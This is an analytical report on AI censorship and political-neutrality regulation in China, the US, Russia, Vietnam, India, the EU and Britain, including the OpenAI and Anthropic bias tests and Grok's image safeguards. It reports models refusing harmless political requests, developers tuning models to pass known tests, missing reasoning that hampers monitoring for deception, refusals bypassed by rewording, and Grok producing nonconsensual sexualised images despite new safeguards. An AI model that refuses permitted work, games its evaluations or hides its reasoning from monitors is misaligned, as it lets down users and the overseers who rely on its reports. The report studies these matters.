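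*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found a different sign of censorship in a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the model refused certain kinds of requests, it often ended its written reasoning immediately after starting. Forcing the reasoning to stop early had only a limited effect on whether the model refused, so the missing reasoning seems to be mostly a symptom of the censorship rather than a cause of the refusals. The missing reasoning matters for safety because some developers hope to catch deception by reading a model's reasoning, and they can't do that if the model writes none.

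All this work depends on access to models' parameters. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba did not release the parameters of the latest edition of its flagship model, Qwen. If other Chinese companies also withhold theirs, researchers will have to use older censored models, which may become less and less like the ones people use.

### Whoever sets the values

Alignment researchers Ball and Hackemann worry about what their field is producing. Alignment techniques work regardless of who chooses the values. A government that cannot build a model itself can still force its choice on developers through law. A company can make the choice directly, usually without having to disclose it.

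They accept that people disagree about where legitimate moderation ends and censorship begins. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. China's value mandate would meet the first condition, and a company in any country could meet the second.

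Their comparison of the three points of control shows what each would demand of a censor.

| | Filtering data before pre-training | Post-training | Controls on the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the whole training process | the model's parameters | the running service |
| Computing power | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
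| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

The deeper a control goes, the more it costs, but a government with authority over developers can make them pay.

Ball and Hackemann propose three remedies:

- **Oversight.** Developers would disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Where the state itself is the censor, outsiders would need standard tests for suppression and political bias that work without the developer's cooperation. Existing tests often cover one country or only the divide between left and right.
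- **Competition.** No model will ever be completely neutral, so users should be able to choose among models from different companies and countries.
- **Awareness.** Users would learn to recognise manipulation, much as short courses have helped people to spot misinformation. Researchers would write more honestly about how others could misuse their methods. Most authors did this only superficially when a leading AI conference required such statements in 2020.

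Standard tests look the most useful of these, because outsiders can run them on any model they can reach. Competition does little for people whose government blocks foreign models, as China's does. A frank warning in a paper would not stop a censor from using the paper's method. Ball and Hackemann do not want to stop alignment research, because unaligned models can encourage suicide or help terrorists, and the danger will grow as AI systems act more independently.

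### What alignment adds to a keyword filter

Censors worked without alignment research for a long time, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model. If a censor only wants to keep the word "Tiananmen" off the screen, a filter is mostly sufficient.

Liu and colleagues found that trained models can treat a petition in China differently from one in Canada, which a word list can't do. A filter can block an answer or replace it with a stock reply, but it can't write a plausible substitute that fits the question. Trained restrictions also remain when someone downloads the model. Alignment has therefore added a lot to censorship, particularly censorship that users may not notice.

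It is less clear how much censors would gain from better alignment methods. The basic methods of fine-tuning and learning from human preferences are already good enough to produce the behaviour that Liu and colleagues measured. These methods are also public, so stopping alignment research would not take them away from anyone.

How much new safety research could help censors depends on its subject. Robustness research could help them most, because most of the Chinese models' English refusals failed when researchers reworded the request. A method that made refusals more robust would work on requests for help organising a petition as well as on requests for help building a weapon. Research on detecting lies would tend to hurt censors, because probes that detect lies could also show that an approved answer contradicts information stored in the model. Dangerous-capability tests are of almost no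 use to censors. Interpretability research could help or hurt them, since someone who finds the source of a refusal might strengthen or weaken it.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss the opposing view that jailbreaks safeguard freedom, like software for getting around internet blocking, and that researchers should therefore leave some weaknesses in place. But a weakness that lets a student read about 1989 may also let a criminal write malware. If political and safety signals are separate inside many models, developers might be able to strengthen one kind of refusal and leave the other weak, but a government with a value mandate could then demand that they strengthen both.

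### Does the association damage trust?

If people come to see safety training as censorship, they may oppose laws that require it or distrust safety research. This is plausible, but no published survey appears to have measured whether learning about Chinese censorship changes people's opinion of AI safety work.

Researchers seem to doubt the purpose of some refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on politically sensitive material and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused content with negligible malicious intent. Meta is an American company not bound by China's mandate, so needless political refusals can come from ordinary caution. The paper also found that the pattern of refusals did not depend on the country concerned, whereas Liu and colleagues found a large difference for China. A user who gets such a refusal can't tell whether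 the developer was protecting people or a government, and may doubt justified refusals as well.

Governments can also misjudge each other's safety work. The double meaning of anquan can make it hard to tell whether a Chinese announcement about AI safety concerns catastrophic risks or political speech. Sheehan argues that if American and Chinese leaders know nothing about each other's testing and safeguards, each will assume the other is neglecting safety to win the race. American officials who assume all Chinese safety testing is censorship could make the same mistake even when the information is public. Sheehan recommends regular talks between the two governments, where each side's experts could judge from technical discussion whether the other had thought seriously about a risk.

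## How US federal purchasing rules on neutrality affect developers

A company that sells a language model to a US federal agency may have to accept contract terms about accuracy and neutrality, although the United States has no equivalent of China's test for public chatbots. President Trump set this policy in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued instructions for carrying it out that December in memorandum M-26-04. So far, the rules have required developers to provide documents more than to change their models.

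### Two principles and an exception

The order contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

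The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The White House told OMB to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could therefore argue that it may sell a model with a declared slant, although the requirement that the tool be "neutral" might still rule this out. Disclosure would not help a Chinese company whose model gave a forbidden answer about Taiwan.

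The rules cover language models that agencies buy. They exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to those systems where practicable. They also exempt AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration and models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though the agency should still check those models before use. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

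### What vendors disclose and what they risk

OMB set two levels of disclosure. The first applies to every purchase, and an agency can add the second if it thinks the planned use requires it, for example when buying a chatbot that the public will use.

| Level | What the agency asks for |
|---|---|
| Minimum | The acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles |
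| Enhanced | Training steps that affect accuracy; system prompts; the kinds of output that filters block; red teaming for bias; any training done abroad; changes made for other governments; results and methods of bias tests; controls available to the customer; changes made by a reseller |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, usually summarising its training, known risks and test results. The Office of Management and Budget advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights (parameters). This guidance protects trade secrets, but also means that an agency normally can't examine a model's internal activity for signs of suppressed knowledge, as researchers have done with Chinese models.

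Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing ones before extending those contracts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which had to include a way for staff to report biased outputs. If a vendor does not correct a violation within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

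OMB also told agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) warns that this wording could expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly billing the government falsely. Courts can award three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A vendor might worry about this liability even if no agency ever ended a contract over neutrality.

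The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models but would no longer have these instructions for doing so.

### Protection for buyers or a weapon for officials

Supporters see the rules as protection against hidden ideological tuning. The order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order does not name the product, but the description fits Google's Gemini. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after complaints. Most users would notice a strange picture of a Viking but might miss a slanted summary of a tax proposal, which a civil servant could then copy into a policy paper.

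Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the school. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall thinks that measuring users' perceptions could give policymakers a way to start evaluating bias. However, users may also think an accurate answer is slanted when it contradicts their views.

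Critics reply that nobody can define neutrality well enough to enforce it. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that called true political neutrality in AI impossible in theory and in practice. A model that summarises an argument about immigration has to choose which facts to include and whether to write "undocumented" or "illegal". If every model falls short of the standard, officials can find a violation in any of them and pursue only the companies they dislike.

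The two principles can also conflict, for example over unconscious bias, which the order associates with DEI. Psychologists have studied it extensively and disagree about how well tests for it predict behaviour. A truthful answer would explain both the findings and the disagreement, but a hostile official could read even that as promoting a dogma.

The free-speech objection depends on how far the government's demands reach. The government, like any customer, can generally choose what it buys. But the US Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment can protect contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the court struck down a funding condition that controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. A requirement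 that covers only the version an agency uses would probably be easier to defend than one that makes a company change its public chatbot. This distinction is hard to maintain if a company trains one model for all its customers.

The disclosure requirements seem easier to justify than the neutrality requirement. They let a buyer see how a developer has tuned its model, as supporters want, and give officials less room to decide which views are unacceptable.

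### How a strict draft became a weak clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) published its first draft clause on 6 March 2026, five days before the deadline for agencies. Its version matters because other agencies buy through contracts that GSA negotiates. The neutrality requirement in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was stricter than the executive order in one respect, because it left out the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see.

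GSA made the requirement stricter still in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Jenner & Block. The new draft listed methods contractors could not use to introduce ideological content, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts, so it would have covered all three stages at which a developer can shape output.

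After more than 75 comments, GSA dropped most of this language from the clause that took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies AI or uses it in the work | A language model processes government data | The model is a material feature of the purchase and directly receives or produces government data |
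| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" towards truth and neutrality | The contractor must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Allowed, with no duty to reveal the methods | Allowed, with disclosure only if the government cites bias when acting against the contractor | Allowed, including for ideological content |
| Liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

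In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes were made because the neutrality requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the shorter clause left less opportunity for political misuse, although an official could still try to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, objected that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

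GSA's clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles," but vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. The executive order also still applies to every agency, so another agency could write stricter terms than GSA's.

The software industry group BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards, because a vendor can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. But a developer can train its model to pass a published test, as Chinese companies can with their own question banks. The government could reduce both problems by publishing its scoring criteria and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret.

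### The contract that the government did end

FedScoop, Pullin and colleagues, and Mondaq all discuss the clause, but none describes a contract that an agency refused or ended because a model failed to meet the neutrality requirement. Such a case could still exist, since an agency that picks a rival's bid may never say publicly that the losing bidder's model was rejected for its political answers.

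The best-known break between the government and a developer was over the developer's limits on use, not slanted answers. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes GSA's March draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". According to Mondaq, the Pentagon had demanded terms that allowed any lawful use without safety restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's main list of suppliers.

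Mondaq argues that the March draft extended the same demand to every AI vendor. The draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so developers could apparently have kept refusals trained into their models. But they might have had to switch off filters and usage rules that blocked requests for reasons of company policy, including safety.

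For three months, a draft GSA clause that asked vendors for neutrality also included a demand for unrestricted use, which threatened to override some of their safeguards. GSA removed that demand in June. The draft shows how purchasing power could weaken safety practices quite directly, though the threat would have been just as serious without the neutrality principles.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which it published in October 2025, between the order and the OMB memorandum. Each topic had five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged from each side. On border policy, for example, a neutral question was about security and humanitarian concerns, while another included the claim that the country was being invaded.

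GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 was very biased. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little or no bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

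OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low largely because people rarely ask about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI designed the evaluation's questions, its grading rules and the reference answers used to check the grader, and it used its own model to grade its products. The evaluation focused on American English and excluded answers that relied on web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant. OpenAI reported no scores for competitors, so the results are better evidence of improvement from one OpenAI model to the next than of how neutral those models are.

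### Anthropic's test

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican approach. A model did badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

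Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure was even-handedness, or whether the model engaged equally well with both requests. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused. It does not give every figure for its competitors in the text.

| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledged opposing views (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | not given | not given |
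| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | not given | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Claude did not obviously favour itself as a grader, since it scored two rivals slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader on a smaller sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two AI graders following the same instructions can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

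Llama 4's low score is less certain than the others. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about this model. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

The comparison may also have favoured Claude over GPT-5. Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that it had recently updated to ask for even-handed behaviour, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Gemini still came first, so the prompt can't explain the whole ranking. Customers who connect Claude to their own software can replace Anthropic's system prompt with their own, so a federal agency might get a less even-handed product than the one Anthropic tested.

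The paired prompts also do not measure factual accuracy, which Anthropic lists as a separate aim. A model could score perfectly by writing equally persuasive essays for a well-supported claim and a false one. The test mainly covered American politics, and it included only single answers, so it could miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders repeat the test or change the criteria. Publishing them is a better safeguard against self-serving results than using a second AI grader. But it also lets developers train for the test, so a high score on a later model would be less convincing unless someone wrote new questions. Both companies have since released new models, which the 2025 scores do not cover.

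### What came before the order

Much of this work began before the order and so cannot be an effect of it. Anthropic had trained models to have traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. It had reported political bias assessments with its models since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI said its October evaluation resulted from a months-long effort, which could have begun before or after July.

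The order may still have affected the timing and publicity. OpenAI published 11 weeks after the order and Anthropic 16 weeks after, when both had reason to show federal buyers that their models were neutral. General political pressure would have encouraged the same thing, and so would commercial motives, because a chatbot that alienates people on one side of politics loses customers.

Companies may also have influenced the government. OMB held listening sessions with the industry that autumn. Its memorandum then gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", a method that closely resembles Anthropic's, as an example of a bias evaluation. If OMB adopted an existing practice, the memorandum created little new work for large developers but gave smaller vendors a new test to run.

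### Documents, refusals and guardrails

The requirement to provide system cards could encourage safety work at companies that publish little. A vendor without a card would have to describe its model's risks, and in doing so might find that nobody had tested for some of them. The requirement adds little for the leading American developers, which already published such cards.

OMB set no minimum score and no list of dangers that a card must cover. A vendor can therefore satisfy the minimum level with a well-written card that reports few serious tests. The enhanced level is more detailed, but OMB told agencies to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. It covers red teaming for bias, for example, but not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. A company that wants a federal contract and has one spare evaluator would have a reason to assign that person to test for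 political bias.

Testing for neutrality probably displaces little other work at a large developer because, like China's content tests, it takes little computing power. Anthropic's comparison used 2,700 answers from each of six models, or 16,200 in all, and software graded them. Staff time is harder to estimate because neither company published it.

Both evaluations count refusals as a fault, whereas China's rules require models to refuse many political questions. American developers therefore have less reason to make their models avoid politics. But some political refusals protect people from manipulation. Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric for political advertisements or propaganda, while the company's evaluation asks for persuasive political essays. A developer under pressure to reduce refusals might weaken its restrictions on propaganda while trying to pass a test of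 persuasive writing. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to discuss built-in safety policies with their AI suppliers, since the June draft no longer let a contractor excuse a violation by pointing to the supplier's commercial practices.

GSA's final clause also contains duties that could help safety. According to FedScoop, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. A developer could still weaken its safeguards, but it would have to disclose significant changes to the government. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that systems must also give the government reasonable means of human oversight and a summary of the steps they record. This encourages better logging, but the clause creates no direct demand for interpretability research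 because it does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

### New wording at the standards institute

The US standards institute, NIST, began changing its priorities before the order. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new agreement for outside researchers working with NIST's AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of them, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The agreement also dropped earlier language about fixing discriminatory behaviour in models and about tracing and labelling synthetic content. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI.

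The White House's AI Action Plan, released on the same day as the order, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. These changes had a similar aim to the order, but the order did not cause them.

The new wording may have moved effort away from fairness and misinformation. A researcher who wants to work with a federal institute has less reason to propose a study of racial bias after the institute stops asking for one. But the wording is weak evidence of how people spent their time, and some may have continued the same work under another name. The older framework also remained in use. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA's final clause relies on version 1.0 of the framework to decide which subcontractors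 must follow the clause. That version still includes fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Whether frontier testing changed

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show that it continued to test for frontier risks after its name changed. CAISI also measured political narratives in some of these evaluations. But the evaluations do not show whether it did more or less frontier testing than it would have under its old priorities.

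OMB's memorandum M-26-04 excludes agencies' development of testing methods for general use, such as standards for red teaming AI capabilities. It therefore gives CAISI no direct reason to replace a test for weapons assistance with one for political bias, although budget decisions elsewhere in the government could lead CAISI to do so.

There is no good evidence that the neutrality rules have increased or reduced frontier safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic did not report moving staff between political-bias evaluation and safety testing. Both also have reasons unrelated to the rules to test for severe dangers, including their own safety policies and state frontier-safety laws. The purchasing rules are recent, and at least one large developer, Anthropic, was measuring political bias before them.

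## How other countries' rules compare

Russia is preparing an official examination of AI models' answers on patriotism, the family and other "traditional" values. The European Union and California require developers of the most capable models to assess severe dangers, such as help with weapons and loss of control. The EU and Britain also enforce laws on illegal content, and in January 2026 one developer changed its chatbot's safeguards within days of regulators' first steps. Comparing these regimes can help show whether developers test for whatever their governments ask about, although the countries also differ in wealth, politics and the companies they host.

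### Russia's examination of values

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's AI law in July 2026, after the lower house of parliament passed it in two days. The framework law has only 13 articles and covers models with at least one billion parameters, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). One of its principles is "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as translated in Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

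CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026) reproduces the law's list of these values, which includes human rights, mercy and humanism as well as patriotism, service to the Fatherland, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. A developer could use the list to support opposite answers to the same question. If a user asks whether a man may refuse military service on grounds of conscience, the developer could cite "rights and freedoms" to justify answering yes or "service to the Fatherland" to justify answering no.

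Two special statuses put the principle into practice. A "sovereign" model must come entirely from a Russian developer, while a "national" model may use foreign components with an open licence. Both must run in Russian data centres and pass a check against Russian law and traditional values. According to Meduza, an industry source said in June that the model from Sber, a state-controlled bank, fitted the sovereign category and the model from Yandex, an internet company, fitted the national one.

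Developers with either status can get state support and access to government data for training. The government may also reserve some uses for these models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect this to affect mainly state information systems, though the final list of reserved uses could be longer. The law does not ban other models, including foreign ones. China is stricter. In a six-country comparison led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), the legal scholar Ge Chen describes a de facto ban on most foreign generative models there.

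An earlier draft would have required developers to fine-tune sovereign models to reinforce traditional values, a requirement that T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* criticised. The final law requires a successful check but lets the developer choose the method.

The digital ministry published draft rules for this check on 27 November 2026. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* and TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026) describe the examination, and CNews describes what follows it:

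1. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. It also describes the model's architecture, training and computing infrastructure.
2. The institute questions the model through its programming interface, with no limit on the number or content of the questions. It compares the answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges.
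3. If the result is positive, the developer applies to the digital ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for approval.
4. A government commission decides whether to grant the status, and the ministry enters the model in a public register.

The ministry plans to start on 1 March 2027, so no model has yet passed or failed under these rules.

This examination would be more independent than the tests in the Chinese standard, where developers write their own question banks. But it might test the model itself less directly. The Chinese 90% threshold applies to output before any filtering, while the Russian institute would see the output that comes through the programming interface. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that the interface for Sber's GigaChat included a censorship filter. Unless the institute asks developers to switch such filters off, a company could pass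 by filtering its answers and leave the model largely unchanged.

The ministry estimates the total cost to developers at 498 million roubles over six years and counts 1,490 companies that the rules might affect. That is an average of about 334,000 roubles per company, a trivial sum for Sber. But the count covers every owner of registered Russian software with AI features, and most of them probably have no billion-parameter model to submit.

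The computing requirement would exclude more companies than the cost of the examination would. Each computing cluster a developer uses must reach at least one exaflops (a billion billion operations per second) for a national model and four for a sovereign one. If the ministry means the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, one exaflops is roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small laboratory could therefore fail to qualify even if its chatbot gave patriotic answers.

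### Who may see the questions

Yandex responded to the law by proposing a national set of test tasks and reference answers. It presented the concept at a working group meeting on 13 August, according to Kommersant's *Нейросети на скрепах* (2026). A source told the newspaper that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wanted the test kept secret so that developers could not tune their models to it. Companies replied that a secret test could be unreasonably hard to pass and would slow development.

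The FSB's worry applies to any published test, including the American bias evaluations. But Rafael Gilmurakhmanov, a developer quoted by Kommersant, noted that changing one part of a model's behaviour can affect another. Companies release new versions every few weeks, and he thought that a blind retest of each would make the release cycle several times longer. Another specialist agreed that the reference answers should be secret but said the test would be a lottery if developers did not know even its categories and thresholds.

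One proposed compromise was an open test for practice and a closed test covering the same subjects in different words. The November draft seems to favour the companies, because it calls for the test tasks to be published. TV Rain reports that they would be updated and published no more than once a year. A developer could then spend months preparing for a fixed set of questions, unless the institute used its unlimited access to ask different ones.

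Companies were less successful on the choice of examiner. Officials were discussing several accredited laboratories in August, according to RTVI's *Тест на патриотизм* (2026). Market participants hoped that competition between them would limit the damage from vague criteria. The draft names only one institute, though developers could contest its findings.

The August plan also included attempts to get round a model's restrictions with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text it receives. This part of the Russian scheme could help technical safety research most, because a defence against prompt injection also protects an agent that handles email or payments. Kommersant and TV Rain mention no such test in the November draft, and neither describes any test for help with weapons or for loss of control. The FSB and another security agency are to assess models for state systems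 separately, but they may concentrate on ordinary information security.

Russian models were restrictive before the AI law. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested models on questions about political figures in 2025 and found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both had very high refusal rates in Russian and appeared to use stock refusal texts. The AI law cannot have caused these refusals. Older laws are a more likely influence, since courts have already punished Russian technology companies for content. RTVI lists fines of between 1 million and 3.5 million roubles against two streaming services for "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations. A researcher who first tested these models in 2027 could easily mistake restrictions that were several years old for effects of the new examination.

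### Vietnam's broad prohibitions

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, includes a principle about cultural values but no test for compliance with it. The law affects outputs mainly through Article 7, which prohibits developing, providing or using AI to break any law, or to deceive or manipulate people with forged or simulated people and events.

Lawyers quoted in Lam Le's *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (2026) think the law's wording is intentionally broad, because it gives local authorities extensive powers and room for interpretation. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that companies might be liable when users trick a chatbot into doing something illegal. That risk gives developers a reason to make their restrictions harder to bypass, but also to refuse anything that looks doubtful, much as Chinese companies do.

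The part of Vietnam's AI law that resembles a risk-management rule sorts systems into three levels. The definition of high risk includes significant harm to life, health or national security, and Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* explains that the strictest duties apply only to systems on a list issued by the prime minister. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The classification depends on a system's effects on people and does not specifically require tests of the most capable models for frontier risks.

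Developers have mostly responded in public by asking for clarity. BSA complained that the Vietnamese government, which drafted its AI law in three months, left too little time for serious comment. Patrick Keil of the law firm DFDL told AFP that businesses would remain uncertain about their duties until the government issued more guidance (*Vietnam's AI law takes effect, first in Southeast Asia*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). There is no good evidence yet that the law has changed any model's answers.

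Kazakhstan is a weaker candidate for this comparison. A column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Культурная прошивка* (2026), groups it with countries that want to build their culture into AI, but the evidence is President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's remarks on the importance of Turkic heritage when applying advanced technology. These remarks may influence officials, but they are not a value mandate because they set no standard for an AI system's answers and do not require developers to satisfy a regulator.

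### India's withdrawn permission rule

India briefly asked for something closer to Chinese licensing. In February 2024, Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and not to let their models threaten the integrity of elections.

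The advisory did not specify a test, a pass mark or a procedure for applying. It was also unclear whether an advisory could bind anyone. Start-ups protested that they could not wait for permission, and within days the minister said the rule was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still required platforms to warn users that such models could be unreliable.

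Google began restricting Gemini's answers about elections in India that same month. It had already announced similar restrictions for elections elsewhere, so the advisory probably wasn't the only reason. The episode shows how easily an offensive political answer can lead a democratic government to demand control over releases, and how hard that demand is to sustain without a test or staff to run it. China had the test and the staff, and its companies were used to asking for permission.

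### Illegal content in the EU and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act mostly rely on other laws to define illegal content. They regulate the services that spread such content, and apply to a chatbot mainly when it is part of such a service, as Grok is on the social network X.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year and pay for independent audits. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The assessments must include effects on elections and public debate, so they cover some lawful content, but the law does not prescribe answers to political questions.

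Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to reassess it before any significant design change. Services must also protect children from some content that is lawful for adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service.

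Developers under these laws measure different things from those preparing for a Chinese filing. They look at how often illegal material appears, how quickly they remove it, and whether a new feature makes it easier to produce. Complying doesn't require a model to praise a government, but it also doesn't require testing whether the model can help make a pathogen.

### How Grok's safeguards changed

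In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs posted on the platform. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or with their clothes removed, and some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

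Governments reacted within days. India ordered X on 2 January 2026 to review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours. On 8 January the European Commission told X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. The next day X restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could.

Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X went further, saying it had introduced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

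The country-by-country block is the best evidence that law mattered. If X had been responding only to public disgust, it would have had little reason to make a safeguard depend on the user's location. The case is also clearer because one company changed one product within two weeks, whereas the studies of Chinese models compare different companies. Publicity, advertisers and app stores may still have contributed, and the governments acted so close together that nobody can say which had the most effect.

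The changes were also incomplete. In tests Reuters published in early February, reporters asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round. X had apparently restricted its public feed more effectively than the chatbot.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, partly to determine whether X had assessed Grok's image features before launching them, as the Digital Services Act requires. Such an assessment would also have been useful technical safety work, because a tester trying to misuse the features would have found the problem in minutes. Ofcom examined a similar question about X's risk assessments, but the British law did not clearly cover every chatbot, and Ofcom did not extend its investigation to xAI's separate Grok service.

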